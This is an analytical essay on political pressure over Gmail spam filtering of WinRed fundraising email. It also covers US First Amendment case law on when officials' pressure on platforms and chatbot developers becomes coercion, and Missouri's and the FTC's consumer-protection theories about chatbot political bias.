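Google attributed the WinRed warnings to an outside company's blocklist. A spokesperson told The Tennessean, a Nashville newspaper, that the company had added WinRed after campaigns sent WinRed links to Gmail users who had not signed up for them, Reason reported. The list came from SURBL, a Dutch service that tracks web domains appearing in spam, phishing and malware.

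Services like SURBL rely on spamtraps, unused email addresses that exist to catch unsolicited mail. Campaigns should rarely hit one if they write only to people who signed up, but will hit many if they buy or harvest addresses. SURBL's chief executive, Raymond Dijkxhoorn, told Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, that WinRed's mail had consistently been more aggressive than ActBlue's and that a message's politics did not affect listings. An Estonian firm, Koli-Lõks, found the same imbalance in its own traps, where hits from WinRed mail jumped nearly fourfold in the last week of July 2025.

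Hits in two separate trap networks are good evidence that WinRed links were appearing in unsolicited mail. They are weaker evidence that Republican campaigns behaved worse per message, because a platform whose campaigns send more mail will hit more traps even if its lists are equally clean. The July jump also came too late to explain the first warnings, which Google's support staff had already acknowledged by 22 July, the date of an email whose screenshot the Post described.

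A domain blocklist can also lead Gmail to flag a candidate with a clean mailing list because of what other candidates sent. In WinRed's *GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down*, chief executive Ryan Lyk says that about 7,000 campaigns share the platform, and that this protects them because a technology company cannot easily single one out. But sharing the platform also lets a few careless campaigns damage the reputation of a link domain that all the others use.

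SURBL took WinRed off its list on 20 August, a week after the Post's story and eight days before Ferguson's letter, according to emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire*. Reason saw no warnings when it recreated the video's test, or when it repeated the test with direct links to WinRed and ActBlue. But its article responded to Ferguson's letter, so it probably ran the tests after the listing had ended. The results are therefore weak evidence that the earlier warnings never happened, and Google more or less concedes in its own explanation that they did.

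On 15 September Google announced that Gmail no longer used SURBL's data. WinRed had been off the list for 26 days by then, so the decision did not release any WinRed mail still held back because of SURBL. It meant that a new SURBL listing could not cause trouble for Google, but Gmail lost a signal that also covers phishing and malware. WinRed credits Republican pressure and cites a letter in which Google told Ferguson it had committed to stop using the outside lists. emailexpert, which writes for the email industry, has little sympathy for WinRed but also thinks politics drove the decision.

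They are probably right. Google acted 18 days after the letter, reported the change to the official who had threatened it, and stopped using the whole list even though the disputed entry had already been removed. Google may have had a technical reason, but it had publicly attributed the listing to unsolicited mail, which is a reason to keep a blocklist.

The change did not end the complaints. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) argued that Google had fixed only what it got caught doing. Townhall reported that in March 2026 Inbox.GOP, a project that tracks where Republican email lands, posted an example of Gmail flagging a Senate committee email with a WinRed link as dangerous. The warning said the link's destination had hosted phishing sites before. If the example is typical, SURBL was not the only reason Gmail flagged WinRed links.

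Nobody has established how much the filtering cost Republicans. Buzzetti's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* gives a precise-sounding number, but any such figure depends on what people would have given if Gmail had not filtered the emails. Comparing WinRed's income with ActBlue's would attribute to Gmail the effects of everything else that differed between the parties that summer. A better method would compare WinRed donors who use Gmail with those who use Outlook or Yahoo, before, during and after the listing. Even that could mislead, because SURBL's list is widely used and the other services may have flagged the same links. Donors who missed one appeal may also have responded to the next one or to a text message.

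Buzzetti, who runs a conservative advocacy group, has a better argument about the power of email providers. Even if bad sending habits triggered the filters, four companies (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL) decide whether most donation links reach supporters, and campaigns have little leverage over those companies.

### The 2026 program

Google announced the Gmail Verified Sender Program on 17 August 2026 in an update to its Help Center. The program began on 8 September, eight weeks before the midterm elections and a day before a Republican convention in Dallas. It helps verified political committees "reliably deliver policy-compliant and non-abusive messages" to personal Gmail accounts, according to Help Center text quoted in Wheeler's *Election Spam Is About To Get Even Worse In Your Inbox*.

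Candidates, parties, political action committees and other political organisations that are tax-exempt under section 527 of the tax code can join the program if they have registered with a federal, state, local or tribal election authority. The program excludes charities and advocacy groups, even if their work is political. Campaign Verify, a non-profit, checks each committee's identity and web domain. Google charges nothing, but the identity check costs about $100 for a two-year election cycle, according to *Gmail Verified Sender Program* (Cocito, 2026), a guide from the Democratic software firm NGP VAN.

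Members must keep their spam rate below 0.3%, or fewer than 300 complaints per 100,000 counted messages, averaged over 14 days. If a member breaks this rule, Google can suspend it for seven days or remove it from the program, and its mail goes back to standard filtering. A suspended member that fixes the problem gets back in automatically within seven days.

The limit is less demanding than it looks. CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* (2026) notes that Google has asked every sender to stay below 0.3% since February 2024. The rate also counts only messages that reached the inboxes of engaged users, so a sender whose mail mostly goes to spam can have a very low one. If the program gets more mail into inboxes, more people will be able to complain, and some members' rates should rise. The RNC had argued in court that its own rate was within Google's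 limits. Staying within them did not entitle it to anything in 2022, but doing so is now a condition for verified status.

| | 2022 pilot | 2026 program |
|---|---|---|
| Who could join | Federal candidates' committees, party committees and leadership PACs | Most registered political committees, including state and local ones |
| Identity check | Google, using FEC records | Campaign Verify |
| Treatment of mail | Skipped normal spam detection | Not fully disclosed; members that lose their status return to standard filtering |
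| Protection for users | A prompt with the first message, and an opt-out that sent later mail to spam | The 0.3% limit and Gmail's usual spam, block and unsubscribe buttons |
| DMARC setting | Had to quarantine or reject mail that failed the check | Bulk senders need DMARC but can set it to take no action |
| Duration | Ended on 31 January 2023 | No announced end date |

The stricter DMARC rule comes from Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*. In the first version of its 2026 rules, Google told members not to share a sending IP address with other senders, which would have been awkward for small campaigns that use a mailing firm. The email delivery blog Spam Resource (2026) reported that Google later clarified that members did not need a dedicated IP address.

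Writers disagreed about whether members bypass the spam filter. Horne (2026) wrote in *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails* that they avoid the usual filtering, while Cocito told Democratic campaigns that the program "isn't an allowlist" and that Google still weighs reputation and complaints. In the most careful reading, from CaptainDNS, active members must get something different if suspended members go back to standard filtering, but Google has not explained what. Campaigns have a weaker promise than under the pilot, which guaranteed that the first message would arrive in the inbox.

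### How far pressure explains the program

Google spokesperson José Castañeda said the company wanted to give campaigns and users long-term clarity and to "connect people with the emails they want to receive". Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic digital strategist, thought Google was trying to "placate a false, bad faith narrative from Republicans", though he said there could in theory be another reason. Both comments appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

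Republicans broadly welcomed the program. Mike Hahn of the fundraising firm Frontline Strategies called it "long overdue" (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*). Some Democrats feared that the program would help "scam PACs", which raise money and spend little of it on campaigns, while others hoped to gain because their party has generally been better at raising money online.

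The FTC's warning explains Google's decision better than the lawsuit does. The lawsuit is a poor explanation because Google had won the appeal seven months earlier. Republicans had also complained about Gmail for years, and just before an election the program gave them a version of what they had asked for. But the evidence that pressure influenced Google is weaker here than for the blocklist. Google announced the program almost a year after Ferguson's letter and, unlike in 2022, did not refer to anyone's concerns. It had already tested the idea and had been tightening its rules for all bulk senders since 2024. It also opened the program to both parties, on terms that careless senders from either party will fail to meet. Republican pressure probably contributed, but Google might have built something similar without the letter.

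The program could also test the original complaint. Amanda Elliott, a Republican digital strategist, told the New York Times that it might be a "put-up or shut-up moment", because campaigns would find out whether their politics or their poor sending habits had put their mail in spam. Testing this would require figures on how many committees from each party joined, how many Google suspended and how much of their mail reached inboxes. A month after the election, no such figures seem to be public.

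Republicans got a Gmail that no longer uses SURBL's data and a route to verified status that did not exist when the RNC sued, though the RNC won no damages, court order or admission of bias. The Ninth Circuit refused to make Google liable partly because liability might discourage useful filtering. By then, Google had given up one of its filtering tools after a letter that did not open an investigation.

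## When government persuasion becomes illegal coercion

Ferguson's letter to Google, unlike the Republican lawsuit, raises the question of how far an official may go in pressing a company to change its system. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech", but it does not bind private companies, so Google or OpenAI could favour one party without violating it. Officials may criticise a company as harshly as they like but may not use their powers to make it suppress views they dislike, and much jawboning falls between the two.

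### Threats without an order

The basic rule comes from *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), a U.S. Supreme Court case about notices sent to a book distributor. Rhode Island's legislature had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent publications. The commission sent the distributor lists of titles it considered "objectionable" for readers under 18. In the notices, it asked for the distributor's "cooperation" and mentioned that the local police had the lists and that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer later visited to check, and the distributor stopped circulating the books.

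The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, and it insisted that it was only advising booksellers of their rights. The justices still ruled against it, because the distributor had reasonably taken the notices as threats and so had not complied voluntarily. They thought the informality made things worse, because the commission could clear a book from the shelves with no hearing and no judge, while a prosecutor would have had to prove at trial that the book was obscene to convict a bookseller. The state conceded that several of the listed titles were not legally obscene. Four publishers brought the case, rather than the distributor that had received the threats.

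The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously applied the same rule 61 years later in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance through companies she regulated, and some of the policies broke state law. The NRA alleged that after a school shooting in Florida in February 2018, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and told them she would be "less interested in pursuing" violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Two months later she sent insurers and banks letters urging them to consider how dealing with the NRA might harm their reputations. Lloyd's cut its ties with the NRA, and Lloyd's and two other firms agreed to fines totalling $13.3 million.

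A lower court had dismissed the case because it found the letters even-handed in tone and thought the meeting looked like a regulator negotiating over real violations. The justices reversed because the lower court had looked at each event in isolation. The justices asked whether Vullo's conduct, "viewed in context, could be reasonably understood to convey a threat" of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. Some of the insurance was illegal, and Vullo could pursue those violations, but not as a way of silencing the NRA. Because the case was at an early stage, the justices assumed the NRA's allegations were true and did not decide whether they were.

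Courts usually weigh four factors: the official's word choice and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the message refers to adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to warn lower courts against treating the list as more than a guide. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts admit the line between persuasion and coercion is not always clear, and Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* makes a similar point.

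### An invented letter to a chatbot developer

Suppose the head of a state technology regulator, who can investigate and fine AI companies, sends a chatbot developer this letter:

> Your chatbot tells users that the governor's housing policy has failed. My office considers these answers misleading and harmful to public debate. As you know, we are also reviewing your company's handling of customer data, and I would take prompt correction of the answers into account when deciding how to proceed. Please let me know within 14 days what changes you have made.

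The courteous tone helps the regulator only a little, since Vullo's letters were courteous too. In the final sentence she takes for granted that the company will change the answers, which counts against her. The Rhode Island commission's notices had the same problem, and the justices described them as "phrased virtually as orders".

Her authority makes the letter much harder to ignore. In *Vullo*, the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that a New York group would react differently to a strongly worded letter from the local federal prosecutor than to one from an out-of-state school board. This regulator is already reviewing the company and can open a case against it. The same letter from a state legislator with no enforcement powers would look less threatening, although a lack of direct authority does not by itself rule out coercion.

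Evidence of how the company perceived the letter has to come from inside the company. If a company lawyer wrote in an email that changing the answers should "make the data review go away", and engineers edited the system prompt the next day, that evidence would resemble the Lloyd's board minutes, which recorded that the investigation had turned the gun issue into a "regulatory, legal, and compliance matter". If the company instead replied that it stood by its answers, the regulator would have a better defence. But the legal test is how a reasonable recipient would understand the letter, so the letter can be an unlawful threat even if the company resists it.

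The letter mentions an unrelated review and hints that cooperation will help, though it does not say that the company will face a fine. That is very close to the deal that Vullo allegedly offered Lloyd's. The regulator could not justify the letter by proving that the company had mishandled customer data.

A court would probably find this letter coercive. It would probably not find coercion if the regulator had criticized the answers in a newspaper and left out the data review and the deadline. She could also lawfully threaten a fine if the chatbot told customers that a paid subscription was free, because she would be enforcing a rule against deception rather than punishing an opinion.

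Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed this last distinction in her own opinion in *Vullo*. Governments enforce most laws by threatening penalties, so coercion violates the First Amendment only if it also violates somebody's freedom of speech. In the Rhode Island case, the commission silenced the publishers by threatening their distributor. The invented letter involves no third party like the publishers, because the company that received the threat also built the system that produced the answers. The regulator could therefore argue that she had suppressed nobody's speech.

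Most of the factors point towards coercion in the case of Ferguson's letter. He leads an agency that can take Google to court, he mentioned possible enforcement, and Google responded within weeks. But he wanted Gmail to deliver more political email, so the letter did not silence the campaigns. To claim a First Amendment violation, Google would have had to argue that filtering email is a form of expression.

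### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

The U.S. Supreme Court has come closest to this question in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Texas and Florida had passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large social media companies moderate posts. The Texas law barred them from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint, and its main sponsor said the companies were silencing conservatives. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But five justices said Texas was unlikely to succeed in enforcing its law against Facebook's News Feed or YouTube's homepage.

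They reasoned that choosing and arranging other people's speech is itself expression. A newspaper does this on its opinion page, and parade organisers do it when they decide who may march. Facebook and YouTube have written standards for what they will remove or demote, and their algorithms apply those standards to billions of posts. A state may not override such choices "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

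If the same reasoning covers chatbots, it and *Vullo* together give developers strong protection. A legislature could not legally order a developer to make its chatbot describe the governor more favorably for the sake of balance, and a regulator could not legally use a threat to get the same result.

However, the majority did not address feeds that respond "solely to how users act online", without any content standards of the company's own. Gmail's filter may be closer to that kind of feed. Google usually defends the filter by saying it follows objective signals. That is a sensible answer to an accusation of political bias, but it makes it harder to claim that the filter expresses Google's own judgment. Many systems also combine users' behaviour with the company's standards. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* concludes that it is unclear how the ruling applies to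 an algorithm that mostly follows users' preferences but also screens for rule violations.

In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice at all when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a large language model determines which posts are hateful. That case is harder than one in which people decide to remove posts that support a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, because that algorithm carries out their choice. She also asked whether First Amendment protection would shrink if executives abroad made the decisions, since foreign companies located overseas have no First Amendment rights. She left both questions open. They matter because, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, points out, she was one of only five justices who joined the majority opinion in full.

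Justice Clarence Thomas thought the majority should not have discussed the two feeds, because it could have decided the case without doing so. He wanted the lower courts to consider common-carrier rules, which the Republican National Committee tried without success to use against Gmail. Advocacy groups also disagree about how much the case settled. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, from the privacy organisation EPIC, emphasises that states can still regulate moderation if they have a better reason than political balance. The digital rights group EFF reads the protection more broadly, as covering personalised feeds whenever a company follows its own rules, but it too acknowledges that the justices analysed only two services.

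Neither of those services writes its own text, so *Moody* does not settle whether a chatbot's answer is its developer's speech. The argument for protecting the answer depends on how much the developer's choices shape it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish specifications for their models, much as Facebook publishes its standards, and a developer can deliberately change a model's political stance in post-training.

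The argument against protection is that nobody at the company chooses a particular answer, or even sees it, before the user does. Some of a model's values may also not come from its developer's choices, just as the reward models inherited different preferences from their base models. A court that shared Barrett's doubts could find it hard to call such a preference the company's own view.

A developer probably has its best claim that an answer is its own speech when the answer follows from something its staff wrote, such as an instruction to stay neutral on disputed political questions. Its claim is weaker when the answer is accidental, as the ranking of presidents may well have been. A company under pressure would naturally say in public that it never intended the answer, but saying so undercuts its argument that the answer was its speech. Whether or not the old answers were its speech, the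 company could still object to an official who dictated a new specification or system prompt, because people write those.

Users might also have rights. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to "receive information and ideas", but it lets people sue over that right only if they have a specific connection to the speaker. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has a closer connection than someone who might have read a stranger's post, but would still need to persuade a court that the answer came from a speaker.

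### Why the Missouri plaintiffs lost

Even when speech is clearly protected, someone must be able to prove that the government interfered with it. That was the main problem in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued dozens of federal officials and agencies under President Joe Biden for allegedly pressuring platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

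The record of more than 26,000 pages included some mundane contacts. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) pointed out examples of misinformation, and platforms often asked the agency to check facts. The FBI warned of foreign influence campaigns. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) passed on reports about election posts, typically adding that it would not reward or punish a company for its decision.

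White House officials were more aggressive. Rob Flaherty, the director of digital strategy, complained about a post Facebook had left up, saying "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Another official, Andy Slavitt, told Facebook that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". In public, officials raised possible changes to antitrust law and Section 230, and in July 2021 Biden said the platforms were "killing people".

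Barrett, writing for six justices, held that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the personal stake federal courts require before hearing a case, so she did not decide whether any of this was coercion. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court order would probably remedy. These plaintiffs wanted an injunction against future pressure, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them because of something one of the officials did.

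To use past restrictions as evidence, the plaintiffs had to match each one to a particular official, platform and topic, and show that the pressure came first. Jill Hines, a health activist in Louisiana, came closest to doing so. Facebook deleted one of her groups in July 2021, three months after a White House official had suggested that it stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation. But the official had not suggested deleting groups, and Facebook had replied that it had already removed all health groups from its recommendations. Facebook had also started limiting the reach of her pages in October 2020, before the White House contacts began. By the time she sued in August 2022, those contacts had become infrequent.

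Even if Facebook had adopted a policy under pressure, an order against the officials would not make it drop the policy, because Facebook was not a party to the case and could keep enforcing its rules.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Thomas and Gorsuch, argued in dissent that the majority was wrong to require Hines to link each restriction to a message from an official, because Facebook's policies governed all its decisions and the White House had pushed it to tighten them. He wrote that after Biden's remark, Facebook asked officials how to "get back to a good place" and expanded its COVID-19 rules within weeks. He also cited a Facebook executive's explanation that the company had removed posts claiming the virus leaked from a laboratory because it was "under pressure from the administration and others to do more".

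Most claims about political pressure lack this kind of internal evidence, but the phrase "and others" leaves it uncertain how much of the pressure came from the administration. Alito argues convincingly that the White House influenced Facebook's policies, but as Barrett shows, that doesn't explain every restriction on Hines, whom Facebook had already been restricting. Barrett also found serious mistakes in the trial judge's findings. For example, the judge cited a "streamlined process for censorship requests" at Twitter, but the underlying emails concerned an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter.

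The NRA had an easier task than the *Murthy* plaintiffs, who needed evidence. It needed only plausible allegations, and it could describe one official, one meeting and a company that gave in immediately.

### How the Missouri case ended

The case went back to Louisiana, where the trial judge allowed the plaintiffs to look for more evidence of standing. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that condemned the previous administration's pressure on platforms, so the government now broadly agreed with the plaintiffs. One of them, Jay Bhattacharya, withdrew because he had become head of the National Institutes of Health, a defendant in the case.

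The two sides settled in March 2026. For ten years, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening to punish social media companies for leaving up protected speech, and from directing or vetoing their moderation decisions. Judge Terry Doughty approved the decree, according to Particle News' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media*.

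The settlement's injunction is narrow, covering only the plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. It does not cover chatbots or bind the White House, whose staff had sent the most aggressive messages. If an agency breaks the terms, the judge can order it to retract its statements but cannot award damages. The parties agreed that the settlement was not an admission of anything, and it meant the courts did not have to rule on whether the officials had broken the law. Senator Eric Schmitt, who had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general, nevertheless announced in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans.

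Schmitt's successor, Andrew Bailey, was among the lawyers for Missouri when the case reached the Supreme Court, and he later sent the letters to chatbot companies about their rankings of Trump.

### Why developers get little protection in practice

A company that receives an unlawful threat can sue, but it often has good reasons to comply instead. Editing a system prompt takes an afternoon, while an investigation can last years even if the company expects to win. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Vullo* that intermediaries are often "less invested in the speaker's message" and so less willing to anger a regulator. Google, for example, had little reason to fight for SURBL's blocklist. Developers that care more about the principle at stake may resist, and Anthropic went to court in its dispute with the Pentagon.

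Large technology companies also depend on the government in many ways unrelated to the subject of a complaint. Alito's dissent in *Murthy* listed Facebook's exposure to antitrust cases, its reliance on Section 230 and its need for the White House to negotiate a deal on transferring data from Europe. A company may think of these even if an official never mentions them.

If the developer complies, its users are left to bring the case, and *Murthy* makes that very difficult. *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* (Sperry, 2024) concluded that challenging "backdoor censorship just got a lot harder". It would be harder still with a chatbot. Facebook told Hines when it penalised her posts, but chatbot users get no notice when an answer changes. A user who noticed the change would have to show that an official had pressed that developer on that topic beforehand, and then rule out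 a routine model update as the cause. If the developer had built the change into its training, stopping the official would not restore the old answer.

Officials also tend to apply pressure in private. The White House emails became public only because the plaintiffs obtained them through the lawsuit and a congressional committee issued subpoenas. People need evidence of a threat to bring a convincing case, but they may have to sue to get it. Voters cannot punish officials for threats they never hear about. Even a plaintiff who proves coercion may get no money. The justices left the lower court free to decide that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages if the law was not clearly established when they acted.

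### What officials must be free to say

A looser standard would also have drawbacks. In *Murthy*, the Biden administration argued that a president and senior aides are entitled to speak out on urgent public matters, and that its officials had mostly asked questions and criticised companies for not keeping their commitments. During a pandemic, a health agency that knows a claim is false should be able to tell the platforms spreading it. Facebook had approached the CDC for reliable information in early 2020. If judges treated every complaint from a powerful official as a threat, officials might stop passing on useful warnings, and companies could use the First Amendment to avoid enforcement of ordinary consumer law.

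Alito had a good reply to part of this argument. Presidents have always used their position to persuade the public, he wrote, but Flaherty and Slavitt emailed and phoned a company in private. Public criticism also lets voters and the company's other critics judge whether the official is right.

The law permits most of what the administration said it needed. *Vullo* allows officials to condemn views forcefully and to prosecute real violations. The Missouri settlement lets agencies give companies information and call posts wrong, as long as they do not attach a threat. CISA's practice of telling platforms that it would take no action whatever they decided shows that agencies can work within these limits. A regulator who thinks a chatbot is wrong about housing policy could give the developer the same assurance and let it decide whether she is right.

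## Consumer protection law as a threat over chatbot answers

An official who dislikes a chatbot's opinions generally cannot ban them but may be able to challenge them as false advertising. Consumer protection law lets officials act against companies that mislead customers, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements. Andrew Bailey tried this approach in July 2025 as Missouri's attorney general, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a national version a year later.

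The argument is that a company tells customers, outright or by implication, that its chatbot is accurate or neutral, and reasonable customers believe it, but the company has built the chatbot to favour one side. The bias matters to customers because some would have chosen another product if they had known about it. The company has therefore deceived them, even if every slanted answer was legal.

A company accused of deceiving customers about its chatbot's slant could change either the chatbot or the advertising. A developer that openly sold a left-wing chatbot would deceive nobody. The theory therefore helps an official who wants different answers only if the company would rather change them than admit to a slant. Most companies with customers in both parties would probably prefer to change the answers.

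### The Missouri letters

Bailey's evidence came from MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as censorship by technology companies. On 23 June its researchers gave six chatbots the same instruction: "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically in regards to antisemitism." ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI put Donald Trump last. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek put him first. Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer.

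The chatbots' explanations show that their answers depended heavily on the choice of criterion. Grok and DeepSeek cited the embassy move and the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states. ChatGPT and Gemini gave weight to Trump's remarks after a far-right rally in Charlottesville in 2017, an episode that DeepSeek counted in his favour because he had condemned antisemitism afterwards. Meta AI marked Trump down for threatening Harvard's tax exemption. It put Joe Biden first, although it said its search results held no direct information about his stance. The researchers suggested another criterion, the number of antisemitic incidents, which by the Anti-Defamation League's count rose from 2,026 in 2020 to 9,354 in 2024.

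Meta AI gave a poor answer, but that is not evidence that anyone at Meta designed it. The comparison was also uneven because four of the chatbots could use a search engine, while the researchers ran DeepSeek without one. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from the web pages that the searches returned that day.

On 9 July Bailey (2025) wrote to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that three of the six chatbots, "including Microsoft's own Copilot", had rated Trump "dead last". He accused Microsoft of misleading Missourians with this ranking and cited the test as his source, but Copilot was the one chatbot in that test that refused to answer.

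In the letter, Bailey asked whether Microsoft had ever designed its algorithms to disfavour people because of their politics, and whether it had reason to believe they did so in practice. He requested all documents about using the AI system to suppress "any particular input in order to produce a deliberately curated response". He also requested all documents and communications about the training data, weighting or design behind Trump's ranking. Platformer pointed out that the first request could cover nearly everything a company has written about training a model.

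In the press release, the Missouri Attorney General called this a "formal demand letter". In the letter itself, the Attorney General requested Microsoft's "voluntary compliance", named no penalty for refusing, and only asked the company to get in touch if it needed more than 30 days.

The consumer protection claim in Bailey's letter has a gap. He wrote that people were "supposed to believe" chatbots deliver facts free of bias, but he did not quote any advertisement in which Microsoft had said so. He also needed the ranking to be false. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, argued that no judge would find an objective answer to a question about the best president, because the answer depends on a person's values. That seems right, since somebody who asks for a ranking of presidents is asking for an opinion and can reasonably expect at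 most that nobody has rigged it.

Bailey also suggested that the answers might disqualify Microsoft from the "safe harbor" that federal law gives to "neutral publishers". He was referring to Section 230, which Google cited in defence of its spam filter and which also protects websites from liability for what their users post. But as Brown explains, this protection depends on who created the content, not on the publisher's neutrality. If a chatbot's answer is the company's own content, Section 230 does not cover it, however balanced it is. Losing the protection would matter only if the answer broke another law, such as defamation law, and an unflattering ranking of a president does not break one.

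Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that Bailey could enforce consumer law but could not use the threat of an investigation to change how a company's product talks about Trump. Kazaryan and Haek, writing for the free-speech think tank The Future of Free Speech, noted that Bailey appeared to be doing what he had accused the Biden administration of doing in *Murthy*. Under the *Vullo* test, his power to investigate and his reminder that he had it count against him. In his favour, he asked for explanations and did not tell the companies to change their chatbots' answers.

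Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, told Platformer that officials often use such letters to obtain internal emails in which employees criticise conservatives. They can then publish the emails and demand policy changes. Winning in court may therefore not have been the aim, and even a company that expects to win has a reason to avoid having its emails searched.

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not reply when Platformer contacted them. No lawsuit or published response seems to have followed the letters. Catherine Hanaway has since succeeded Bailey as attorney general. Nobody appears to have asked the ranking question enough times before and after July 2025 to show whether the answers changed.

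Other attorneys general have written to the same companies about harms that are easier to identify. In *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced a letter that linked chatbot conversations to self-harm and violence and demanded safeguards. Whether a conversation contributed to an injury can be very hard to prove, but it is a question of fact, unlike how five presidents should be ranked.

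### Two complaints from Congress

In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded information from 16 technology companies. He wanted to know whether the Biden administration had pressed them to "censor lawful speech" in their AI products, according to Platformer. This was a reasonable subject for Congress, but the demand also made developers aware that a powerful committee was watching how they restricted their models.

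Bailey's complaint came four months after Jordan's, and Platformer described it as the logical opposite. Jordan suspected that developers restricted their chatbots too much, while Bailey wanted to know why they had let their chatbots criticise Trump. To satisfy both men, a developer would have to loosen its rules in general but restrict criticism of the president.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had a stronger complaint on the facts. In October 2025 she wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Gemma, a family of Google models that anyone can download. When asked whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape, Gemma had invented an accusation. She called the answer defamation, linked it to what she considered a pattern of bias against conservatives, and wanted Google to shut the model down until the company could control it.

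Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. It said it had built Gemma for software developers and had never intended the public to ask it factual questions. Blackburn's letter is the most likely cause, because the change came quickly and was close to what she had demanded. The removal limited who could easily reach the model but did not change the model itself. Developers could still use it, and people who had downloaded a copy kept it.

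Unlike a ranking, which expresses a judgment, Gemma's answer made a factual claim that was false. It was still weak evidence of political bias, because language models invent stories about all sorts of people. Showing bias would require asking the same question about many politicians from both parties and finding that Gemma made up more accusations against Republicans.

### What the FTC thinks consumers expect

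The FTC's theory is broader than Bailey's because it does not depend on any particular answer. On 1 July 2026 the agency invited comments on a proposed statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Its commissioners had voted 2–0 to seek comments (FTC, 2026). Trump had ordered the statement the previous December, telling the FTC to address state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs of AI models".

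Before this, the FTC had mostly used Section 5 against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a legal blog. For example, it had pursued DoNotPay for claiming that a chatbot could replace a lawyer, and Workado for overstating the accuracy of a tool that detects AI-written text. Investigators could check both claims by testing the product.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC bases its new statement on how AI companies market their systems. The FTC argues that by presenting them as tools for solving problems, companies represent "explicitly and implicitly" that the systems give the best output the technology allows. It reasons that people trust these systems with their studies, health, money and relationships, and so expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise. The FTC concludes that a company that deliberately steers its system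 towards another goal is probably deceiving them, whatever its motive.

The motives the FTC lists include a state law, the developer's own politics, and public pressure over politically sensitive answers. If Google had given in to Bailey and quietly trained Gemini to rank Trump higher, it would have been steering the model in the way the FTC describes, with public pressure as the motive.

According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), the FTC does not treat false answers caused by technical limits as Section 5 violations by themselves, so Gemma's invented accusation would probably not qualify. The FTC also accepts that developers may block illegal content and prevent cyberattacks. A company can pursue other goals if it discloses them prominently. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and the disclosure must be more prominent the further the system departs from what users expect.

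It is unclear how the FTC's approach would apply to the documents in which developers already explain their models' values. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public and fairly candid, but most users have probably never opened either. The approach might require developers to put some of that information in the chat window.

The evidence about what consumers expect is thin. The FTC cites one developer's finding that people accept a system's output without further checking more than 90% of the time. They may do so because the task is trivial or they can see that the output works, so the figure is weak evidence about whether they expect political neutrality. In *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, a critique on Techdirt, Fentonmiller (2026) complained that the agency had not identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer.

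In a joint comment, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026) made a similar point about the lack of surveys and complaint data. They also argued that the FTC's footnotes undermine its case. One footnote quotes xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" alongside Anthropic's description of Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". The groups take this as a sign that developers openly promise different things and customers choose between them. But a customer who read either slogan would expect accurate answers, which is the point the FTC most needs to establish.

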